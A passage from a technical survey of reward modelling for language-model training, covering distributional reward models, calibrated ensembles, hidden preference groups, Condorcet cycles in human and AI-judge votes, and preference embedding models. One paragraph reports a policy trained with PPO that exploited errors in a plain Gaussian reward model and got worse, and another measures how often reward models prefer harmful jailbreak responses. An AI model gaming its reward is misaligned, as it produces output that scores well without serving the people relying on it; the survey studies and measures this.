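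The same proof shows that a Gaussian model can't represent the Pell Grant case, where the less popular answer has the higher average utility, because in a Gaussian model the answer with the higher mean always wins a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a categorical version, which assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. It can represent a small group with extreme opinions, or two separate peaks, and it can also produce cycles. For example, if A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

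### Detecting mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines comparisons where annotators chose the more helpful response with comparisons where they chose the more harmless one. The models' input did not indicate which instruction applied. To measure the effect of this missing information, the researchers calculated r², the share of the total variance in utility that comes from differences between responses' mean utilities. For the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

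They then used the spread to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and counted how often the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The categorical model did so 32.1% of the time when it scored responses by their mean, but only 13.4% at the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The spread was clearly useful here, although the conflict came from two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. They also tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy with these models.

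### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add labels for single responses. They set two quality thresholds, t₁ < t₂, and record whether each response reaches them. If it reaches them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  m = t₁ + s · z₁

If 84% of people think a response reaches a threshold of 0 and 16% think it reaches a threshold of 1, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2. In a direct comparison, each response would get half the votes, although opinions of the second vary about four times as widely. Two thresholds are necessary because one would give a single equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

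During training, the model fits the vote share for each pair of responses and predicts whether each response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. Existing datasets lacked threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them by scoring the responses with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 judge, then placing the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The table shows the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models on two benchmarks, with threshold labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge.

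| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Gaussian | Gaussian with thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM | PPE-P | 59.2% | 59.5% | 60.8% |

On the fourth dataset, HelpSteer2, a model with thresholds had the lowest cross-entropy on PPE-P, at 0.660. Adding a variance without thresholds made little difference to accuracy. With thresholds, accuracy improved a lot on RewardBench but only slightly on PPE-P, where the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref was still more accurate.

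It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fixing the scale, because the threshold labels also add judgements from a strong external model that the baselines were not trained on. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels would separate the two effects. An earlier paper, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), ties a categorical model to an absolute scale with labels of "good", "normal" and "bad". Adding those labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

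Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO and to pick the best of several responses. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, graded the results. The versions with thresholds did best at picking responses, and their policies stayed stable throughout PPO, while the plain Gaussian model's policy soon got worse because it exploited errors in the reward. Picking responses by a lower quantile of their predicted reward improved the results further. This supports using the spread of predicted rewards to choose cautiously, but UltraRM-13b gives each response a single score, so its grades can't show whether the spread matches human disagreement.

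The threshold labels are weak evidence of such disagreement because each response gets one label from one external model. Labels from many people would be better, but a single standard deviation would still combine lasting differences between people with each person's inconsistency. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* fits an uncertainty scale but does not assume that it measures annotator noise, and shows that differences in response length can affect the fit.

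### Matching vote shares with several reward functions

Another approach is to train several reward functions and give each a weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer B, functions with 70% of the total weight should score B higher. A developer can then train a separate policy on each function and show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

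In practice the match is approximate. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the mean squared difference between the two shares is at most ε, and the paper proves that about 1/ε functions are enough. A simple version of the proof is to pick k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. For a pair with a true share p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k annotators must do at least as well as this average, so 25 functions can achieve ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. The number of functions needed does not depend on the size of the population or the number of prompts.

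This proves that a small ensemble exists but doesn't show how to find it, since nobody observes an annotator's whole reward function. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with every vote share known exactly. The paper's method therefore trains the functions one at a time. It fits the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, and adjusts the weights after each addition.

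The experiments used ensembles of up to eight 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. PersonalLLM's ten "annotators" per pair are scores from other models. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model, which always sides with the majority, and the gains levelled off at around six. The reward models in an ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another.

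On MultiPref, however, a single function that always votes with the majority is easy to beat. The average majority there is 63%, so such a function is off by 37 percentage points on average, and its mean squared error is at least 0.137. Always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.065, and two functions with exactly opposite scores and equal weights would make that prediction every time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares would be a harder baseline to beat, since it can predict intermediate probabilities.

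A well-calibrated ensemble may also include functions that most people would strongly reject. The paper proves that developers can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration. It defines an outlier as a function that disagrees with the population more than β times as often as the best possible function does, plus a margin, and guarantees that outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. This guarantee is weak on data as divided as MultiPref. Even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of votes, so with β = 3 no function could count as an outlier, and with β = 2 the limit on outliers' weight is 100%.

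Pairwise calibration also doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement. The theory assumes every annotator has a definite preference in each pair, so the ensemble represents every even split as two opposing groups. If people were choosing at random, the ensemble would still contain functions that favour each side.

### Recovering the groups behind the votes

Even if the camps are real, anonymous comparisons cannot identify them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof. Suppose half the annotators score responses by some function r and the other half by −r, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a score gap d, the preference probability is

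½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½

for every pair, because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The same data would come from people who had no preferences at all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* accepts this limit and looks for any ensemble that matches the vote shares, without claiming that its members correspond to real groups.

Asking people to choose among three responses can distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose half of them score a short, a medium and a long summary at −3, 0 and 3, and the other half score them at 3, 0 and −3. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if people had no preference. But when people choose among all three, 48% choose the short summary, 48% the long one and 5% the medium one, whereas people with no preference would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice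 per person is enough to recover the distribution of preferences, if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem requires each person's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, the responses to be sufficiently varied, and preferences to be independent of which responses people see. Splitting rankings into separate pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, discards this information.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Their method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a policy for each type. For the two opposite types, its best policy predicted 58.4% of preferences correctly after training on three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% after training on pairs. Policies trained with the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices helped, but with one choice per user,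 the method still missed much of the difference between the types.

Another option is to record which comparisons come from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two linked comparisons per person are enough to estimate how much people's preferences vary. They train a model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two choices, then apply it to the same choice twice. If person u prefers B with probability p_u, this gives the average of p_u². Subtracting the square of the average p_u leaves the variance of p_u between people, which is zero if everyone has the same preference probability. Annotators don't have to repeat any question, because the model learns from people's answers to different ones. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model generalises. Datasets that record annotator identities, such as MultiPref, already contain the links this method needs.

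## How often preferences form cycles

A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if everyone in it is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three summaries:

- The first person ranks A first, then B, then C.
- The second ranks B first, then C, then A.
- The third ranks C first, then A, then B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This loop of majorities is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

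Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". If each person ranks the options consistently, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two thirds, the limit given earlier.

### How much consistency a score requires

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three levels of stochastic transitivity. They differ in how often A must beat C when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The last column gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8.

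| Condition | How often A must beat C | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | At least half the time | 0.5 or more |
| Moderate | At least as often as the weaker of the other two preferences | 0.6 or more |
| Strong | At least as often as the stronger of the two | 0.8 or more |
| Bradley-Terry | The log-odds must add up | Exactly 0.857 |

Weak stochastic transitivity is enough to rule out Condorcet cycles, but the Bradley-Terry model requires strong stochastic transitivity and further conditions. The earlier example, in which A beat B at 0.7, B beat C at 0.7 and A beat C at 0.6, meets the weak condition but not the moderate or strong one. Gaussian reward models, which give each response a mean and a variance, always meet the moderate condition but can fail the strong one. Preferences can therefore differ greatly from Bradley-Terry without containing a cycle, and a study that rejects strong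 transitivity hasn't necessarily found cycles.

### When cycles become almost certain

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues study when a reward model can match the majority's preferences. They require only that, in each pair, the response preferred more than half the time gets the higher score. If there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

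The argument above shows that preferences based on scores can't form a cycle. To assign scores when there are no cycles, we start from any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. The path never returns to an earlier response, so it must stop at one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, remove it and repeat.

Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. In a cycle of four, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

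Suitable scores exist by the theorem, but training may not find them. In the earlier example, the preferences had no cycle, yet a Bradley-Terry fit ranked B above the Condorcet winner A.

Liu and colleagues then prove that with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the simplest case, where each labeller is equally likely to give any ranking, three labellers form a cycle over three responses with probability 12/216, or about 5.6%. If a larger set of n responses is split into separate groups of three, each group forms a cycle independently of the others, so the chance that no group contains one is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and at least 99.6% for 300.

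The result also covers the Luce model, a less uniform case. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller ranks the responses by drawing them one at a time, choosing each remaining response with probability proportional to its weight. For the result to hold, the weights must stay between two fixed positive limits.

These assumptions weaken the case against reward models considerably. Under the Luce model, a labeller prefers response i to response j with the Bradley-Terry probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), where λ is a response's weight. If the weights differ, the population as a whole has no cycles, and the theorem's cycles arise because only a few labellers vote. For example, if A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labellers form a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but 101 labellers do so less than 0.1% of the time. If the weights are equal, cycles persist however many people vote,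 but every preference probability approaches 50%, so it hardly matters which response the policy produces.

Whether a small panel's cycles matter therefore depends on whose preferences the developer wants to match. The cycle is real if the developer wants to match only the three labellers, but it is mostly sampling error if they stand for a large population.

The assumption that there are very many responses is also less natural than it looks. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, but many are paraphrases of each other, and others are so bad that almost everyone ranks them last. Because the weights have fixed limits, no response can be overwhelmingly better than another, however many there are.

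### Whether a cycle among poor responses matters

Under the theorem, a cycle counts even if it is among responses that a trained policy would rarely produce. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. A beats B with probability 0.51, B beats C with probability 0.51 and C beats A with probability 0.54, but D beats all three, with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No scores can reproduce every majority, but a Bradley-Terry fit still puts D first if all pairs are equally common, because D has the highest average win rate. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on D, so the order of the other three stops mattering.

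Poor responses can still affect training indirectly. The Bradley-Terry scores of good responses depend partly on how they fare against bad ones, and a strong KL penalty keeps some bad ones in the policy. But a cycle among the top responses is more serious, since every response then loses to some other and there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses grows, though their proof assumes the same Luce model and a fixed number of labellers.

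### Loops in one chooser's answers

The theorem assumes that each labeller has a consistent ranking. The classic evidence against this comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky asked students to choose between five gambles, two at a time. Across the list, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some students' choices formed a cycle because they took the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked much the same, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the list. Tversky had picked the eight participants from a group of 18 because they had shown this tendency beforehand, so the experiment shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

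Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later re-examined this kind of evidence, notably in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person who faces the same choices many times may rank the options differently on different occasions. Her most frequent choices can then form a loop for the same reason that the three people's majorities did, even if each of her rankings is consistent. So they tested whether the sum of the three probabilities in each loop exceeded the limit of 2 by more than chance would explain, and for most participants it did not.

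In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. They presented each pair to each model repeatedly, in both orders and with four prompt wordings. Some majority choices formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

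Chawla and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a single ordering with random noise in nearly all cases, even when the wording and presentation order were fixed. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ordering, predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single model in most cases. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, which is 19th in population, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Different orderings can evidently reflect confusion about a fact as well as competing values.

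However, their test is for strong transitivity, so it doesn't measure how many choices form cycles. It also assumes equal noise for every item, so a Gaussian model with a single order of means but unequal variances could fail it too. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to essentially one ordering, so several orderings can't explain every violation.

### AI judges

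The rate of cycles matters more directly for AI judges, because developers train models on their verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to compare responses to instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. The study averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses, then counted the instructions on which the judge's verdicts about three responses were inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback.

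| Judge | Study | Inconsistent triples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |

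A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would form a loop in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are loops. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to that level. Swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, so averaging over both orders often left its preference near 50%. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because they cannot form a loop, so random choice would give a rate of at least a third there. None of the seven judges is a current model.

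Position bias doesn't explain every loop, because GPT-4-Turbo still formed some on instructions where all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the responses were swapped. It formed loops most often when the three models being compared were similar in quality, at a rate of 8.5%, compared with 4.0% when each was clearly better than the next. The count also treats a preference probability of 0.49 the same as one of 0, because both are below 0.5. Many of these loops probably consist of near-ties, which a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would fit with nearly equal scores and little error.

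A judge that produces fewer loops isn't necessarily better. The three judges in *LFQA-HP-1M* all agreed with human choices between 68% and 69% of the time, although their rates of inconsistency differed by a factor of three. Xu and colleagues also found that asking a judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more loops.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to a group connected by loops, not the share of triples that form loops. Suppose a judge ranks 14 responses in a consistent order, except that it prefers the last to the first. Only 12 of the 364 triples (3.3%) form loops, but all 14 responses belong to one connected group.

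### Human votes on model responses

Few studies have measured cycles in human votes on responses to the same prompt, and no published rate seems to exist. This is partly because of how the data is usually collected. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. When a labeller ranks several responses at once, as for InstructGPT, that labeller's comparisons can't form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences, but most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment is labelled as preferred if it was posted later than another and still got a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle because the preferred comment always has the higher score.

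Collecting one vote per pair wouldn't give a useful estimate of how often preferences form cycles, even with three responses per prompt. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with A beating B at 0.7, B beating C at 0.7 and A beating C at 0.845, and a different person votes on each pair. The three votes will form a cycle 15% of the time, although the population's preferences don't. Detecting a real cycle takes repeated votes on each pair. If two thirds of people prefer one response, about 53 votes give an 80% chance of detecting that majority at the 5% significance level, while a 55% majority takes more than 600. Showing that a cycle exists requires detecting a majority in all three pairs. Statistical tests designed for this purpose, such as the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), also need repeated votes.

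The closest substitute is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of its conversations, which involved 20 models, and found a loop among three models ranked 12th or lower: gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection of Arena models, making it the Condorcet winner there, although the votes violated several stricter assumptions about preferences.

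Even that loop may be due to chance, since 33,000 conversations across 190 pairs of models is only about 174 per pair, including ties. *Game Arena* (2026) shows how easily small samples produce cycles. In its games of Werewolf between eight language models, samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full dataset contained none.

Tests on larger samples of Arena votes do reject the Bradley-Terry model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested 15,001 decisive votes and rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that the win rates came from a single score per model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million votes to find where the scores fail. Votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than Bradley-Terry predicts, as if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. For different sizes of the same generation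 of model, the figure was 26%. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

This failure involves no cycles, because Bakshi and colleagues multiply the score gap between related models by a positive number, which changes the size of a majority but never reverses it. The correction barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and models that can represent cycles were almost no better at predicting held-out votes.

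Arena results still don't settle the question for reward models, because they pool votes across prompts. If one model is best at coding, another at writing and a third at giving advice, the pooled votes can form a cycle that appears on no single prompt. Pooling can also hide cycles that occur on individual prompts. Xu and colleagues found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments on individual instructions, but none among the 20 models after averaging over instructions.

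### Treating cycles as noise

If most cycles are errors, a developer could remove them and keep the Bradley-Terry model. Yu and colleagues treat cycles in AI judges' labels as errors. Within each group of responses connected by cycles, they rank the responses by number of wins and drop the labels that conflict with the ranking. This removed about a fifth of the training data. With a judge trained on the rest, 50.5% of responses were in such groups, down from 64.3%. The judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6%, but it did so with less training data, so the removed labels were evidently of little use.

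Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support for careful data cleaning in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs, selected 26 million with the help of human annotators and AI judges, and trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version gave almost no improvement. In one family of reward models built on Gemma 2, the original beat every variant with a modified loss. Better data mattered more in these tests than a different model of preferences.

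*Skywork-Reward-V2* is about data quality, but its filters would also remove many cycles. One filter keeps a pair only if its label matches the ranking given by a reward model trained on human-verified data. That model gives each response one score, so its scores must contradict at least one label in any cycle. The filter would therefore break both real Condorcet cycles and those caused by careless labelling.

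The benchmarks can't distinguish between the two either. Most of them consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better, and a model that gives each response a single score can always rank any one pair correctly. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the average further, to 88.6%, which suggests that many of the original labels were mistakes. But if some of those labels came from a minority with different tastes, reversing them would also have raised accuracy on a test where only the majority's answer counts as correct.

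## Models that can give any pair any probability

A Bradley-Terry model can get probabilities wrong even when preferences contain no cycle, because it calculates every comparison from a single score per response. General preference models avoid this restriction by taking both responses as input. Developers build them either by putting both responses into one prompt for a language model to compare, or by turning each response into a short list of numbers and calculating the preference from the two lists.

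### Both responses in one prompt

A pair model reads the prompt and both responses as a single text. To compare summaries, Munos and colleagues told the model it was an expert rater, showed it a text with two summaries and asked it to answer "1" or "2". They used the model's logit for one chosen token as the log-odds that the first summary is better. PairRM, another early pair model, joins the prompt and the responses with separator tokens and adds a classification head, a small layer that turns the network's final state into a number. Both designs can train on ordinary winner-and-loser pairs, using the logit or the head's output in place of the gap between two reward scores.

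Preference probabilities should satisfy P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. Equivalently, swapping the responses should only change the sign of the log-odds, a property known as antisymmetry or skew-symmetry. A pair model doesn't guarantee this. It might give A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first, and B a probability of 0.6 when B comes first, for a total of 1.4. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang and colleagues say this happens because a language model can use the first response as context when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training helps, but they describe the output as still highly asymmetric.

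*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a squared-error penalty when the model's answers in the two orders are inconsistent, which encourages antisymmetry but doesn't guarantee it. Running the model in both orders and averaging, as researchers do with AI judges, guarantees antisymmetry but doubles the computation.

A pair model already requires a lot of computation, because K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With ten responses, a pair model needs 45 comparisons, or 90 in both orders, while a reward model needs ten passes. With 64 responses, the pair model needs 2,016 comparisons, or 4,032 in both orders.

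*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* avoids this growth by comparing each response with one fixed reference answer, so K responses need only K comparisons. But this again gives each response a single number, its probability of beating the reference answer, and single numbers can't represent a loop.

### One vector per response

Zhang and colleagues propose a preference embedding model, which is antisymmetric by construction and needs only one pass through the language model per response. It works in four steps:

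1. The language model reads the prompt with one response, and an added layer turns its final state into a vector of 2k numbers. These form k pairs, and each pair (a, b) is a point in a plane.
2. To compare two responses, the model rotates the first response's point by 90 degrees in each plane and takes the inner product with the second response's point. For points (a, b) and (a', b'), the result is ab' − ba'.
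3. The model multiplies the result for each plane by a weight λ, which is never negative and depends only on the prompt, and adds up the planes.
4. The total is the log-odds that the first response wins, and σ turns it into a probability.

In symbols, the score is

s(y, y') = Σ_l λ_l ( a_l b'_l − b_l a'_l )

The paper calls the rotation a "skew-symmetric operator". Swapping the responses changes the sign of every term, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. A response compared with itself scores 0, which gives a probability of 50%. The number of pairs still grows with the square of K, but comparing two short vectors takes almost no compute next to running a language model. The training loss also accepts soft labels.

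If the two points lie at distances L and L' from the origin and at angles θ and θ', then ab' − ba' equals L L' sin(θ' − θ). Suppose there is one plane with a weight of 1, and the vectors for three summaries have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The score for A over B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, which is sin 120°. B over C and C over A have the same score. Since σ(0.866) = 0.70, each summary beats the next 70% of the time. On such a loop, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every pair 50% and has an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.608 for the embedding model.

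The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If every response y has the vector (r(y), c), with the same positive constant c, the score becomes c(r(y) − r(y')). In practice, Zhang and colleagues scale all vectors to length 1 to keep training stable, which rules out this construction because its vectors have different lengths. With a single plane, the scaled model can only approximate Bradley-Terry, by placing all the responses on a short arc, where the sine is nearly proportional to the angle. With two planes, it can match any bounded set of Bradley-Terry scores exactly. One coordinate of the second plane brings each vector up to length 1 without changing the score.

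### How many numbers are enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can represent any antisymmetric table of log-odds. Their construction gives each response its own plane. In A's plane, A's first coordinate is 1 and every other response's is 0. Each response's second coordinate is half the log-odds that A beats it. When the model compares A with B, A's plane and B's plane each contribute half of the correct log-odds, and the other planes contribute nothing.

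The first construction uses 2n numbers per response for n responses, and a second needs only n when n is even. The guarantee therefore covers a fixed set of responses, with vectors whose length grows with the size of the set. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and the main experiments used only two to eight numbers for each. Ten responses to one prompt have 45 pairwise probabilities. A Bradley-Terry model has nine free parameters to fit them. An embedding model with one plane and vectors of any length has 17, and it needs five planes to have all 45. If the vectors have length 1, a single plane has ten free parameters, nine for the angles and one for the weight.

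The mathematics is older than its use with language models. *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data* (Chen and Joachims, 2016) used the same kind of formula to predict the results of competitive games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved theorems similar to the one above and used them to split a table of results into a ranking and a cyclic remainder.

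*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that one plane can represent a loop, but not a loop plus a response D that beats every member of it. In a single plane, D beats exactly the responses that lie within the next 180 degrees, so the whole loop would have to fit into that half circle. Responses within a half circle always have a consistent order, so they can't form a loop. Two planes are enough, because the first can represent the loop, with D at its centre, and the second can represent D's advantage.

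Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of planes, some loops can't be represented together with such a winner. Their proof assumes one particular set of vectors for the loop, arranged the same way in every plane. It doesn't rule out other vectors that give the same preferences, and their own two-plane construction can represent that loop together with such a winner.

They propose a hybrid model that adds an ordinary reward-score difference to the embedding score. If D's reward is 2 higher than that of each summary in the 120-degree loop, D's log-odds of beating each one are at least 1, whatever the direction of D's unit vector, so D wins at least 73% of the time.

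The cyclic part can also matter when majorities form no loop. In the earlier example, A beats B at 0.7, B beats C at 0.7 and A beats C at 0.6, so the log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three responses, itself included, gives scores of 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves a loop, with 0.43 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, and a model must be able to represent this loop to fit all three probabilities.

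A trained hybrid doesn't separate the two parts this neatly. The separation requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), so the vectors evidently contained some of the ranking too.

### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model can learn loops by constructing some from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third criterion or one of the first two. They labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the loop. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each.

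The embedding model, built on Gemma-2B, predicted 100% of the test labels correctly on all four. The Bradley-Terry model got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper compares these scores to random guessing, but a single ranking can score at most 66.7% on complete loops of three, and three of the four scores are close to that limit.

The experiment shows that the embedding model can fit loops when the data contain them. It doesn't estimate how often human preferences form loops, because the loops in its data came from switching criteria between comparisons. The model was also trained for 50 passes on pairs from small datasets, and the test pairs came from the same datasets.

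Huang and colleagues built a harder version by adding a fourth response that beat the other three on every criterion. The models first learned to recognise this winner, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the loop. The hybrid learned the winner faster than an embedding model with four numbers per response and reached a higher final accuracy. An embedding model with two numbers per response failed to learn the loop, as the half-circle argument predicts.

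### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

Both groups also trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork reward data. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench, where each item has one better and one worse response. Huang and colleagues used its successor, RewardBench 2, where most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy across each benchmark's categories.

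| Model | Numbers per response | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 74.9% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Embedding | 2 | 80.3% | 91.4% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Embedding | 4 | 80.4% | 91.6% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Embedding | 6 | 82.3% | 91.9% | | |
| Embedding | 8 | 81.0% | 91.9% | | |
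| Hybrid | 3 | | | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid | 5 | | | 57.1% | 70.7% |

With Gemma, the embedding model beats the Bradley-Terry model by up to 7.4 points on RewardBench. This lead can't come from representing cycles, because the benchmark only tests separate pairs. Two numbers per response already give 5.5 of the 7.4 points, although unit vectors in a plane are barely more flexible than Bradley-Terry scores. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the unit length or the prompt-dependent weights, and with Gemma all 16 combinations scored above 80%. The lead may come from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline, or from something all the embedding models share, such as the scale factor in their loss.

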